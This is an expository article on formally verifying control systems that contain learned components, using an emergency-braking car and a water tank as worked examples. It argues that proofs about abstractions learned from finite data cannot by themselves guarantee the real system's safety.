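# Verifying control systems that use machine learning, and why an abstraction learned from data cannot vouch for the real system

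## Control systems with learned parts, and what verifying them means

A control system, such as a thermostat or an aircraft's autopilot, measures a physical process and acts on it to make it behave as intended. Engineers traditionally derive the control rule from equations that describe the process, but they increasingly train parts of the system on data. These parts are usually neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets using examples. Verifying such a system means trying to prove that it will meet stated requirements in every situation the proof covers. The proof is about a mathematical description of the system. When that description is also learned from data, it is particularly difficult to know whether the proof holds for the real system.

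Automatic emergency braking is a convenient example because it is familiar and a simple version of its physics can be written in two lines. The system detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not. Twenty manufacturers have completed a 2016 pledge to fit it to at least 95 per cent of the cars, vans and pickups they sell in the United States, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) by the IIHS, a safety research institute funded by American motor insurers. The system became a standard problem in verification research after Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia used it in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017) to study whether an image classifier's mistakes could make the whole car fail.

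### The closed loop

The plant is the system being controlled, in this case the car with its brakes and transmission. The sensor is a camera that takes pictures of the road. Perception software estimates something from each picture, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The controller uses that estimate to set the braking force. The surroundings include other vehicles, pedestrians, the road surface and the light.

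The state of the system is the short list of numbers that describes its condition at one moment. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, analyse a version with two: the distance *d* to a stationary obstacle, in metres, and the speed *v*, in metres per second. Twenty times a second a perception network estimates the distance from a small camera picture, and the controller turns that estimate and the true speed into a braking command *u* between 0 and 1. The car then moves on by one step of 0.05 seconds:

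next *d* = *d* − 0.05 *v*

next *v* = *v* − 0.05 (2.53 + 5.40 *u*)

The car slows by 2.53 metres per second every second with the brakes off, and by 7.93 with the brakes fully on. Suppose it is 30 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 15 metres per second. After one step of full braking, it is 29.25 metres away and travelling at about 14.6 metres per second. The camera then takes a slightly different picture, the perception network produces a new estimate, and the controller issues a new command. This cycle is called the closed loop because each action changes the next measurement.

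In a feedback loop, the accuracy of one component is weak evidence of the whole system's safety. A perception network that overestimates the distance by two metres in a single frame may do no harm, because the next frame arrives a twentieth of a second later, but the same error in every frame can delay braking until it is too late.

Control theorists write all such systems in one general form, which *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) also uses. The next state is *f*(state, command, disturbance), where the disturbance might be a gust of wind or a patch of ice. The measurement is *h*(state, noise), and the command is *π*(measurement), where *π* is the controller, or policy.

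### Where learning enters

A controller can be learned. In the braking problem of Akinwande and colleagues, the controller is a network with two layers of 400 and 300 units, trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial, error and reward. Reinforcement learning can cope with systems too complicated for classical design, but Schoellig and colleagues list no built-in safety guarantee for it when it works without a model of the plant, so any assurance has to come from a separate analysis.

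Control systems also use learned parts for perception, where engineers have little choice. Nobody can write an equation that distinguishes a car from a shadow using pixel values, so a network learns from example pictures to make that distinction or to estimate the distance.

Learning can also supply a model of the plant (*f*) or of the surroundings (*h*). To prove anything about the closed loop, a verifier needs to know which pictures the controller might receive in each state, and no formula gives these for a real camera on a real road. Akinwande and colleagues therefore train another network, a world model, which takes a distance and the height of the sun and generates the picture the camera would produce. They fit it to frames from a driving simulator. In other applications the learned model represents the plant, for instance a vehicle's response to its brakes. In *Neural Network Verification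 in Control*, Everett (2021) lists policies, system models and state estimation among the established uses of networks in control.

The learned controller and perception network run in the car, and their parameters are known, so a verifier can analyse the same functions that will run on the road, apart from small differences in how hardware computes them. If the controller brakes too late, the analysis can expose the fault, and the proof fails. The learned world model is used only in the analysis, where it replaces the camera and the road. If it leaves out something that happens on real roads, the analysis leaves it out too, and the proof can succeed when it should not. The learned model is therefore the weakest point in the case for trusting a verified system.

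### Specification, verification, testing and validation

A specification is a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. Dreossi and colleagues require the gap between the car and the obstacle to stay above 5 metres. Akinwande and colleagues require that *d* never falls to zero and that the car stops within 11.9 seconds.

A specification can itself be wrong. A car that always braked with full force would meet Akinwande and colleagues' requirement wherever physics allows, but nobody could drive it. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a US federal rule, excludes such a car. The car must not hit the vehicle ahead or a pedestrian dummy, and in separate false-alarm tests its automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to the deceleration from the driver's own braking (1 g is the acceleration of gravity).

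Verification, in the strict sense, means proving that a system or a model of it meets the specification in every case covered. In the braking problem, those cases are every starting distance and speed in a stated range and every picture the camera model can generate. Where chance plays a part, the task is to compute or bound the probability that the system meets the specification, as Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*.

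Testing means running the system in particular cases and observing what happens. The federal rule's tests take place on a dry, smooth, nearly level track at 0 to 40 °C, without rain or fog, and never facing a low sun. When the vehicle ahead is stopped, the tester may choose any speed from 10 to 80 km/h if the driver doesn't brake, or from 70 to 100 km/h if the driver does. The rule requires the system to operate at speeds up to 145 km/h, but no test with a vehicle ahead starts above 100 km/h. A passed test at 61 km/h shows what one car did at that speed on that track. Extending the result to 62 km/h, or to the same speed in drizzle, requires a further assumption, usually a reasonable one.

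Falsification is a form of testing that deliberately searches for a case that violates the specification. Dreossi and colleagues had to narrow their search, because a colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power 1,800,000 forms, a number with more than four million digits. They first analysed the car twice, once as if the classifier were always right and once as if it were always wrong. Comparing the results showed where the classifier's answer could make a difference, and they looked for pictures that fooled it only in those situations. Any failure found this way is a real failure of the simulated system, but finding none does not prove that the system meets its specification. Dreossi and colleagues did not expect such a proof to be possible for the complicated models they had in mind.

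Validation checks whether the model and the specification fit the real system and its purpose. According to NASA's handbook for systems engineers, verification shows that "the product was done right", and validation shows that "the right product was done". The manufacturers' pledge, for example, counted a braking system as adequate if it took at least 10 mph off the car's speed in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or 5 mph off in both. A car could meet that specification and still hit the obstacle at 15 mph. Proving that a car meets the requirement doesn't show whether the requirement is good enough, which is a matter for validation.

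The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is also reviewing the federal rule on automatic emergency braking. In November 2026 it proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*), because early tests of 2025 models showed that current systems do not reliably avoid contact at high speed and in low light. It also asked for data on the dangers of unexpected braking.

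Writers use these words differently. NASA defines verification as requiring objective evidence, so a passed test can count. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, treats falsification as a form of validation. Anyone who claims a mathematical guarantee is claiming verification in the strict sense, which is proof over all the cases covered.

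### Reachable sets and the verdicts of a verifier

A proof over infinitely many cases has to handle many at once, usually by using the reachable set, which is all the states the system can reach from a given set of starting states. If the reachable set contains no collision states, no trajectory from those starting states leads to a collision.

Verifiers can rarely compute this set exactly, so they compute a larger set that is sure to contain it. Akinwande and colleagues divide the starting region, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells of 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. One cell covers distances from 30 to 30.6 metres and speeds from 15 to 15.3 metres per second. If the controller could brake with any force at all, every car starting in that cell would, after one step, be in a box with distances between 29.235 and 29.85 metres and speeds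 between about 14.60 and 15.17 metres per second. The range of speeds has nearly doubled, and with 237 steps to go the box would soon become too wide to be useful. To narrow the range, a verifier works out which pictures can occur in the box, which distances the perception network can output for them, and which commands the controller can issue in response. Some excess remains at every step, and Everett identifies its growth around the control loop as a central difficulty of verifying systems that contain neural networks.

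A verifier is sound if every property it declares proved is true of the model under analysis. It is complete if it can also prove every true property and refute every false one. A method that encloses the reachable set in a larger set is sound, but not complete by itself. When the larger set includes a collision state, the model may be able to reach that state, or the state may be there only because the enclosure is too large. The verifier then has to return "unknown" or divide the problem into smaller pieces and try again.

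On the braking problem, with a network that generates grayscale pictures in place of the camera, an earlier verifier by Cai, Fan and Bak proved 2,669 of the 10,000 cells safe, found failures in 3,463 and left 3,868 undecided. Akinwande and colleagues proved 6,536 cells safe, found failures in 3,464 and left none undecided, but this took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Most of the failing cells would fail under any controller. At 30 metres per second the car needs about 57 metres to stop even with the brakes fully on, and by the same equations it cannot stop in time from nearly a third of the starting region.

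Soundness in this sense is a relation between the verifier and the model it analyses. All 6,536 proofs are about a car in which a neural network serves as the camera.

### Why the models come from data

Samari and colleagues explain why it is often impossible to derive a model from known physics instead of learning it from data. In many applications nobody has the equations. Where equations exist, they are often simplified and therefore incomplete, or too complex to use in any analysis. In the braking example, the two-line model of the car ignores slopes, worn tyres and wet roads, and a fuller model would need many more variables to include them. Deriving a model of the camera's images from first principles would require the shape, material and lighting of everything that might appear in front of the car.

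One of the two broad ways to use data is the indirect method, which first fits a model to the data and then analyses the model. An engineer might record brake commands and speeds on a test track, use them to estimate the two constants in the equation for *v*, and then compute reachable sets from that equation. The world model for the camera is another example. Once the model exists, all the established verification tools can be applied to it. The weakness, according to Samari and colleagues, is that the mismatch between the fitted model and the true system is hard to quantify, especially for nonlinear systems, whose responses are not proportional to their inputs.

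A direct method reasons from the recordings without fitting a model. The engineer might propose a safety margin, such as the gap to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop, and check that braking does not shrink it between any recorded pair of successive moments. This avoids errors from a fitted model, but the recordings are finite, and braking must also not shrink the margin between and beyond the recorded moments. Samari and colleagues regard this step from observed to unobserved behaviour as the central challenge of direct methods. An indirect method faces the same challenge when someone claims that the fitted model is close enough to reality.

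Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely the generated pictures resemble simulated frames kept out of training, but they state that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces".

A proof about a learned model holds for the real system only if the model allows for everything the real system can do, but the data used to build the model cover only part of that behavior. What besides the data could justify applying the proof to the real system, and how strong would the guarantee then be?

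## When a proof about an abstraction holds for the system

A proof about an abstraction carries over to the concrete system if every step the concrete system can take has a counterpart in the abstraction. An abstraction with this property is sound. Soundness does not depend on how the abstraction was built, so a learned model can be sound, just like one derived by hand, but it is difficult to show that it is.

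### Abstractions and simulation relations

Write *x* → *x′* if the concrete system can go from state *x* to state *x′* in one time step. For the braking car, *x* is a distance and a speed. An abstraction has its own states, usually far fewer, and its own arrows between them. A map *H* assigns an abstract state to each concrete one. If the abstract states are the cells of a grid, *H*(*x*) is the cell that contains *x*. The abstraction is sound if it meets this condition:

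whenever *x* → *x′* in the concrete system, *H*(*x*) → *H*(*x′*) in the abstraction.

The abstraction may have extra arrows that match no real step, but it may not lack an arrow that a real step needs.

A map is too restrictive if the cells overlap, because one concrete state then belongs to several abstract ones. The general form is a simulation relation, a set of pairs that each match a concrete state *x* with an abstract state *s*. If *x* and *s* are paired and *x* → *x′*, there must be an abstract step *s* → *s′* such that *x′* and *s′* are also paired. Applying this condition repeatedly from a starting state gives behavioural inclusion, which means that every sequence of states the concrete system can run through matches one the abstraction can run through.

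A safety proof needs only inclusion, which compares whole sequences, but simulation is easier to check because it compares single steps. For finite systems, a computer can check simulation in time that grows as a fixed power of the system's size. Checking inclusion is PSPACE-complete, and no known method for such problems has that kind of growth (Alur and colleagues, *Alternating refinement relations*, 1998).

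Program analysts use the same condition in a different notation. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) concerns tools that bound the outputs of neural networks. In that paper, an abstract operation is sound if, for every concrete value that an abstract value stands for, the result of the real operation lies within what the abstract operation returns.

### Why safety transfers

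To use an abstraction for a safety proof, an engineer labels its states. An abstract state is a starting state if any concrete starting state maps to it, and unsafe if any unsafe concrete state maps to it. If a verifier then shows that no path of arrows leads from a starting state to an unsafe one, the concrete system must be safe too.

1. Suppose it were not. Then there would be a trajectory *x*₀ → *x*₁ → … → *x*ₙ from a starting state to an unsafe state.
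2. By the labelling, *H*(*x*₀) is a starting state of the abstraction and *H*(*x*ₙ) is unsafe.
3. By soundness, the abstraction has the arrows *H*(*x*₀) → *H*(*x*₁), *H*(*x*₁) → *H*(*x*₂) and so on up to *H*(*x*ₙ).
4. These arrows form a path from a starting state to an unsafe state, which contradicts what the verifier showed.

The proof uses soundness only at line 3, but applies it *n* times there, once for each step of the trajectory. If the abstraction lacks the transition for even one step, it contains no path matching the trajectory, and the verifier's result does not apply to that trajectory.

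An abstraction can fail a safety check even when the system is safe, because an abstract path to an unsafe state may use an extra arrow that matches no real step. Samari and colleagues call an abstraction complete when a controller meets the specification on the abstraction exactly when it does so on the original system.

### An example with four cells

Let the state be a single number between 0 and 1, such as the level in a tank as a fraction of its height, and let the next level be

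*x′* = 0.5*x* + 0.2.

We divide the range into four equal cells, A to D. The system starts somewhere in C, and the levels in D are unsafe. Because the formula increases with *x*, we can find where a whole cell goes by applying the formula to its two ends.

| Cell | Levels in the cell | Levels one step later | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.25 | 0.2 to 0.325 | A → A, A → B |
| B | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.325 to 0.45 | B → B |
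| C | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.45 to 0.575 | C → B, C → C |
| D | 0.75 to 1 | 0.575 to 0.7 | D → C |

(A level on a boundary belongs to the upper cell.) The arrows form this picture, in which A, B and C also have an arrow back to themselves:

D → C → B ← A

The arrows from C lead to B and C, and the only arrow from B leads back to B. No path from C reaches D, so by the transfer argument no trajectory that starts in C ever reaches a level of 0.75. Four small calculations were enough to prove this for infinitely many trajectories. The proof uses only the arrows out of B and C, so a mistake in the arrows out of A or D would not have affected it.

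This proof can fail with a coarser abstraction. With only two cells, split at 0.5, the upper cell contains both the starting levels and the unsafe ones, so the verifier has to report a possible danger. It must also do so with four cells if the engineer knows the next level only to within 0.2. The levels that can follow C then range from 0.25 to 0.775. This range overlaps D, so a sound abstraction must include an arrow from C to D. Both alarms are false, since every trajectory of the real system settles towards 0.4. Neither abstraction could have missed a real danger, because each has an arrow for every real step.

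Extra arrows can also make it impossible to prove that something will eventually happen. The real system leaves C after at most two steps, but the abstraction has an arrow from C to itself. That arrow allows a path that stays in C for ever, so nobody can use the abstraction to prove that the level will fall below 0.5.

A missing arrow has the opposite effect. Suppose that B is the unsafe cell instead of D, which makes the system dangerous from every starting level in C. The engineer does not have the formula and draws the arrows from four recorded steps, which began at 0.62, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74 and ended at 0.51, 0.53, 0.55 and 0.57, all in C. The resulting abstraction has an arrow from C to C but none from C to B, because only levels below 0.6 cross into B in one step. A correct verifier will prove that the system never leaves C. The recordings are accurate and the abstraction agrees with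 all of them, but the conclusion is false for every starting level in C. Recording one more step would have exposed the error, but the engineer could not have known that one more was enough.

### When the abstraction also has to support a design

In these examples the controller is already part of the system. Engineers also use abstractions to design controllers, which requires a stronger condition. Extra outcomes make an abstraction pessimistic, but it becomes optimistic if it offers commands the real system can't carry out. If an abstraction of the braking car offered a braking command of 1.5, when the real brakes only go up to 1, a design procedure could use that command and produce a controller that stops the abstract car but not the real one.

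Alternating simulation, which Alur and colleagues introduced, excludes this. They treat each transition as a move in a game between the parts of a system. In the form control engineers use, whenever a concrete state *x* matches an abstract state *s*, each command available in *s* must have a corresponding command available in *x*. Every outcome of the concrete command must match some outcome of the abstract one. The abstraction may therefore exaggerate what the surroundings can do, but not what the controller can do.

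*Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (Calbert, Girard and Jungers, 2024) sets out how a design transfers from the abstraction to the real system. Every behaviour of the real closed loop must match a behaviour of the abstract one, every behaviour of the abstract loop must meet the abstract specification, and anything that meets the abstract specification must meet the real one when translated back. The last requirement is easy to overlook, and it means the engineer must translate the specification as carefully as the dynamics.

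They also prove a converse. If a given way of connecting abstract controllers to the real system works for every abstract controller, the corresponding relation must hold. Without the relation, a particular controller might still work, but there is no guarantee for controllers in general.

Alternating simulation guarantees that a suitable controller exists, but the controller may need to know the exact state. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015), by Reissig and colleagues, shows that this drawback is intrinsic to alternating simulation and proposes a stricter relation, in which the abstract and concrete systems use the same command. The real controller then only has to find the cell containing the current state and issue the command stored for that cell. That command must therefore suit every state in the cell. Calbert and colleagues point out that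 if neighbouring trajectories move apart, so many outcomes become possible that the abstract design problem may have no solution.

### Fitting a network to known equations

In the four-cell example, the formula made it possible to check every arrow. A learned abstraction can also be checked if the equations of the concrete system are known. Learning one is still useful in that case, because nonlinear equations are often too hard to analyse directly. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2022) fit a small neural network *N* to a known function *f* that gives the rate of change of the state. They then prove a limit on the network's error and add a disturbance of up to that size to *N*.

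Two programs, a learner and a checker, take turns. The learner adjusts the network to reduce its average squared error at a finite number of sample states. The checker then searches the whole region of interest for a state where the network and the equations differ by more than a chosen bound *ε*. The checker is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of formulas, and it analyzes the region symbolically instead of trying states one at a time. If it finds a state that exceeds the bound, the learner adds that state and others near it to the samples and retrains the network. If it proves that no such state exists, the bound holds everywhere in the region.

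The tank illustrates one round. Suppose the learner has samples between 0.3 and 0.5 and proposes *N*(*x*) = 0.45*x* + 0.22. Its error on the samples is never more than 0.005, so a bound of 0.01 looks cautious. But the checker finds an error of 0.03 at level 1. The engineer can retrain with this sample or accept the larger bound. With a bound of 0.03, the abstraction allows every next level within 0.03 of *N*(*x*). From C it can reach levels between 0.415 and 0.5875, which include every level the real system can reach from C. The arrows out of B and C are the same as before, and the safety proof still holds even though the model is slightly wrong everywhere except at 0.4.

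The abstraction is sound if the equations and the network never differ by more than *ε*. The true rate of change at any state then equals the network's output plus a disturbance no larger than *ε*. The abstraction allows every such disturbance, so every trajectory of the equations is also a trajectory of the abstraction. If the equations already include a disturbance of size up to *δ*, the network has to stay within *ε* − *δ* of the equations without that disturbance. The result covers trajectories only while they remain in the region the checker searched.

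Abate and colleagues use networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the region into cells with flat sides and is linear within each one, so training determines both the cells and the simplified motion inside them. Existing tools can then compute reachable sets for the resulting model.

In 2022 Abate and colleagues tried this on six small systems, none with more than three variables and none needing a network of more than 28 hidden units. The neural abstraction led to a safety proof for all six. An established verification tool for nonlinear equations was much faster on a jet engine model (1.3 seconds against 215) and a steam governor (62 against 219), but its error grew too large to finish on a third system, and it returned no result on the other three. In two of the six systems, the rate of change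 has an unbounded slope near certain states, as the square root does near zero, and many verification methods exclude such systems by assumption. Most of the computing time went into checking the error bound, which Abate and colleagues named as a main obstacle to handling larger systems.

Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, removed much of that obstacle. They divide the region into boxes and, in each one, enclose the equations between two linear functions, which a neural network verifier can handle. If the verifier reports a state where the error seems too large, they evaluate the true equations there. If the error is actually within the bound, the enclosure was too loose, so they split the box and try again. With networks of three layers of 64 units, the method proved the bound for all ten of their test systems in less than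 two minutes each. The earlier checker ran past its one-hour limit on eight of them, including a spacecraft model with seven variables.

One of their experiments shows why the check has to cover the whole region. They trained a network to predict 50 steps of a known quadratic system, and its mean squared error was only 0.002 on data kept out of training. Their method still found 29 states where the prediction was off by more than the permitted 0.1, which could not have been located from the average error. The method certified 99.03 per cent of the region, and a safety proof could use that part as long as the trajectories stayed inside it.

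### Compressing 26 dimensions to two

Even when its error bound has been checked, a grid abstraction grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten intervals per variable, a grid has 100 cells for two variables and 10²⁶ for 26. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) therefore train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses the state to a few numbers and the other reconstructs it. They build the abstraction in the compressed space, called the latent space. They also learn the motion from samples instead of assuming that the equations are known.

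Compression can make states that behave differently look the same in the latent space. In an example from Reed and colleagues, the state is a pair (*x*, *y*) and the compressed state is the sum *x* + *y*. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both compress to 1, but one step later their sums are 1.1 and 0. The compressed state therefore has a set of possible successors, which they learn with a form of Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that attaches an error bound to each prediction. They widen the set by the error bound, divide the latent space into cells and draw an arrow to every cell that the widened set touches. If the error bounds are valid, the abstraction is sound and results transfer back to the original states.

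Their largest example is a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. A neural network steers it using 24 range readings and the direction to the goal. The readings and the robot's position make up a state of 26 numbers, which the encoder reduces to two. Over five trials, the method verified an average of about 48 per cent of the latent space by area, and building the abstraction took about an hour and three-quarters. Some of the rest remains undecided for the reason the small example illustrates. In one cell near an obstacle, Reed and colleagues found two starting states that the encoder compresses to almost the same point, but the robot reached the goal from one and crashed from the other.

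The guarantee comes with a stated confidence of at least 99.99 per cent. This figure covers the chance that the random points used to map the goal and the obstacles into the latent space were misleading. It does not cover the other things the method takes as given:

- The samples are independent and free of noise, and they record the full state.
- The engineer knows which states the system can reach in one step from the region under study. In the experiments, Reed and colleagues took it that the system never leaves the region.
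- The dynamics are smooth enough for the chosen statistical model, with a known limit on how strongly they vary. They derive this limit from a Lipschitz constant, which caps how fast a function's output can change as its input changes.
- There are enough data to have trained an accurate model of the set of successors.

The smoothness assumption is hard to justify for the robot, because its range readings jump when a beam passes the edge of an obstacle, and a function that jumps has no Lipschitz constant. Reed and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that there is a continuous description of the latent motion that includes the jumps, along with some motion that never occurs. The robot's guarantee depends on that argument as well as on the data.

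A smaller experiment by Reed and colleagues illustrates what can be lost when the equations are unknown. They took a system with three variables that spirals in towards a target. Using the equations, they built an abstraction in the original space and proved that the system reaches the target from everywhere. An abstraction of the same space built from data had to allow for uncertainty in the learned motion. This gave its cells arrows back to themselves, like the one at C in the tank example, and the proof failed. Compressing the system to two dimensions recovered almost all of the original result, though still under the assumptions listed above.

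### Known equations and unknown systems

The neural abstraction and the latent-space abstraction are both networks fitted to samples, and the samples may look exactly alike, but the two abstractions differ in what a checker can compare them with. If *f* is a formula, a solver can determine, for all the states in a region at once, whether *f* and *N* ever differ by more than *ε*. Each experiment on an unknown system, where *f* is the system's behaviour, gives the error at only one state, so any claim about the rest depends on an additional premise, such as a Lipschitz constant or a random sampling scheme. Samari and colleagues observe that building an abstraction and relating it to the original both ordinarily require precise knowledge of the dynamics.

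In another experiment, Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with 4.2 million parameters on observed trajectories of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and a network with 67,000 parameters to imitate the large one. After 89 hours of computing, they had proved that the two networks never differ by more than 0.6 in the region they examined. A safety proof for the small network that treats this difference as a disturbance would therefore also hold for the large one. It would not extend to the Lorenz system, because nobody has bounded how far the large network's predictions can be from the system's actual behavior.

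Known equations have a similar limit when they describe a physical machine. Abate and colleagues use "concrete model" to mean the equations, and their theorem applies only to those equations. A network certified against the two-line model of the braking car would share that model's omissions, but engineers can read the two lines and ask what is missing. For the car's camera, a checker has only a finite collection of frames.

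## Why finite data cannot establish that the abstraction fits

A finite record of a system's behaviour cannot establish that an abstraction of the system is sound. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A proof about an abstraction is certain to hold for the concrete system only if the abstraction covers everything that system can do from its starting states.
2. Engineers know the concrete system only through a finite number of measurements.
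3. Any finite record of measurements fits many different systems.
4. Some of those systems violate the specification.

A system that meets the specification and one that violates it can produce the same finite record. Given that record, a learning procedure produces the same abstraction whichever system it came from, apart from any randomness in the training, so the verifier reaches the same verdict. If that verdict is "safe", it is false for the systems that violate the specification. Therefore neither the record nor any proof about a model learned from it can guarantee in advance that the concrete system meets the specification.

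To prove anything, an abstraction has to leave out some arrows between cells, and the record alone cannot justify leaving any out. An engineer could avoid false verdicts by drawing an arrow from every cell to every cell, because that abstraction covers any system. But it includes an arrow from the starting cell to the unsafe one, so nobody could use it to prove safety.

### A band that the samples miss

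The tank from the four-cell example illustrates how two systems can produce the same recordings. Its next level is *x′* = 0.5*x* + 0.2, it starts in C (0.5 to 0.75), and D (0.75 and above) is unsafe. Suppose the engineer doesn't know the formula. She sets the level to 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and records the level one step after each setting, which gives her 101 exact recordings. When she draws an arrow for each recorded move between cells, she gets the same six arrows as the formula gave, and no path leads from C to D. The verifier correctly reports that the tank is safe.

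Suppose a faulty tank follows the same formula except when the level is between 0.553 and 0.557. In that range, a valve sticks open and the next level is 0.9.

| Level now | Next level, ordinary tank | Next level, faulty tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (sampled) | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 0.555 (not sampled) | 0.4775 | 0.9 |
| 0.56 (sampled) | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The two tanks produce the same 101 recordings, so the engineer draws the same abstraction and the verifier again reports that the tank is safe. But the faulty tank enters D in one step from a level of 0.555.

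The band makes up only 1.6 per cent of C, but 4.8 per cent of the starting levels in C lead to D, because levels from 0.706 to 0.714 move into the band in one step and into D in the next. The engineer sampled one of these levels, 0.71. She correctly recorded that it is followed by 0.555, but she did not record the next step, which leads into D.

If she had let every recording run for a second step, she would have found this fault. But she would still have seen what happens at multiples of 0.005 and nowhere else, so she would have missed a fault in a band of the same width around 0.5525, which lies between two of them. A finer grid leaves narrower gaps, but no finite number of recordings closes them all.

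### Causes that nobody measured

Finer sampling does not help at all if the record omits a variable that matters. Suppose the tank has a second supply pipe, and the next level is

*x′* = 0.5*x* + 0.2 + 0.3*w*,

where *w* is 0 when the pipe is shut and 1 when it is open. If the pipe stays shut during the recordings, this tank matches the ordinary one at every level, and even a complete record of all levels between 0 and 1 would not distinguish them. Once someone opens the pipe, every starting level in C moves straight to D.

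If the pipe had been open for some of the recordings, the engineer would have seen the same level followed by two different levels and might have looked for the reason. When a condition stays constant throughout the recordings, the data contain no such discrepancy. For the braking car, that condition could be a dry road, new tyres or an empty boot.

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) recounts that on 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland falsely indicated a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers on duty doubted the warning because the system was new, international tension was low and Khrushchev was in New York. The radar was receiving its own signals reflected from the rising moon, which the designers had not allowed for. Any number of recordings made with the moon below the horizon would have agreed with the designers'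 model.

### Accuracy, smoothness and ordinary engineering

Engineers usually test a learned model on data kept out of training, and a high score is evidence that the model is accurate. If the engineer tests her model of the faulty tank at 1,000 levels chosen at random between 0 and 1, the chance that every test misses the band is less than 2 per cent. For a band a hundred times narrower, the chance is 96 per cent. Random tests can therefore support a claim, with a stated confidence, about how much of the range the model gets right, which is the idea behind PAC guarantees. They cannot establish that the model is right everywhere.

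The share of wrong predictions can also understate the danger in a closed loop. The model of the faulty tank is wrong at 0.4 per cent of levels, but the loop carries twelve times that share of the starting levels in C into the unsafe cell. And if all the test data come from days when the second pipe was shut, a perfect score is not evidence that the model is accurate on days when the pipe is open.

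Another objection is that nature is smooth, so real systems do not contain such narrow bands. For the tank, even a very weak smoothness assumption would be enough. If the engineer knew that a change in the current level never changes the next level by more than 35 times as much, her 101 recordings would rule out every move into D from A, B or C. This factor is only 0.5 for the ordinary tank, while the faulty tank would need a factor of about 142 even if its response rose and fell steadily between the samples and the band. Knowing that a higher current level never leads to a lower next level would also be enough, because any level between 0.55 and 0.56 would then have to lead to one between 0.475 and 0.48.

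The recordings do not contain either of these facts. Neighbouring samples give a figure of 0.5 for both tanks, which is wrong for one of them. The engineer has to get the limit from knowledge of how the tank works. Some physical systems change abruptly, as when a tyre loses its grip, a relay switches, or a range reading jumps at the edge of an obstacle, as it did for the simulated robot of Reed and colleagues.

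Researchers in data-driven verification accept that finite data alone cannot establish that an abstraction fits. Samari and colleagues sort the field's guarantees into three classes: statistical, based on Lipschitz constants, and based on known structure, such as a response that only increases. All three require an assumption beyond the data. In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) consider systems whose dynamics and random disturbances are both unknown. They call strong safety guarantees over many steps "generally infeasible" unless constants such as Lipschitz constants are known in advance, and offer a probabilistic guarantee for one step at a time.

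The argument may also seem to rule out models that engineers use successfully, since all engineering models, including the laws of motion, rest on finite measurements. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

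The argument also applies to models based on the laws of physics, but much more evidence supports them. Physicists and engineers have tested the laws of motion on many kinds of systems. To apply them to a new bridge, an engineer needs to measure only a few constants, such as the strength of the steel, and can add a margin for error. A network fitted to recordings of one system has only those recordings to support it, and its parameters give a reader little idea of what it omits.

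Even a model built on well-tested laws can be wrong about a particular machine. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) describes a car approaching a stop sign. The controller may accelerate only if the car could still stop in time by braking at its next opportunity, and a computer-checked proof shows that the car never passes the sign. The proof assumes a particular braking force. With the full braking of the earlier example, 7.93 metres per second every second, a car travelling at 15 metres per second stops in 14.2 metres. If a wet road reduces the braking to 5 metres per second every second, the car needs 22.5 metres. The theorem is still correct, but its assumption no longer holds, so the car can pass the sign. Fulton and colleagues note that if the equations do not adequately capture the car's behaviour, the safety rule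 derived from them is wrong.

### The dispute over proofs about physical systems

Computer scientists and philosophers were arguing about the gap between a proof and a physical system long before anyone tried to verify neural networks. In a paper for a 1985 meeting of physicians on the risk of accidental nuclear war, Smith asked whether proving launch software correct would make such a war less likely. He answered that programmers write both the program and its specification in terms of a model of the world. A proof of correctness shows that the program and specification agree, so Smith proposed calling it "relative consistency" instead. It does not show that the model fits the world, and Smith wrote that there was no theory at all of how the two relate. In 1960 a warning system mistook the rising moon for a missile attack, and there is no reason to think that proving the system correct would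 have exposed the problem.

Smith made the same point about simulation. Programmers build a simulator from a model, so running a program in it tests the program against the model, not the world. In the braking example, Akinwande and colleagues fitted their picture-generating network to frames from a driving simulator, so even a perfect match to those frames is not evidence about a real camera. Software safety specialist Nancy Leveson later took up the theme, writing in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

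The philosopher James Fetzer made a stronger claim in *Program Verification* (1988). People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a machine causes physical events, which people can know about only through experience and therefore with some uncertainty. Fetzer concluded that using verification to guarantee a program's performance with complete reliability is "not even a theoretical possibility".

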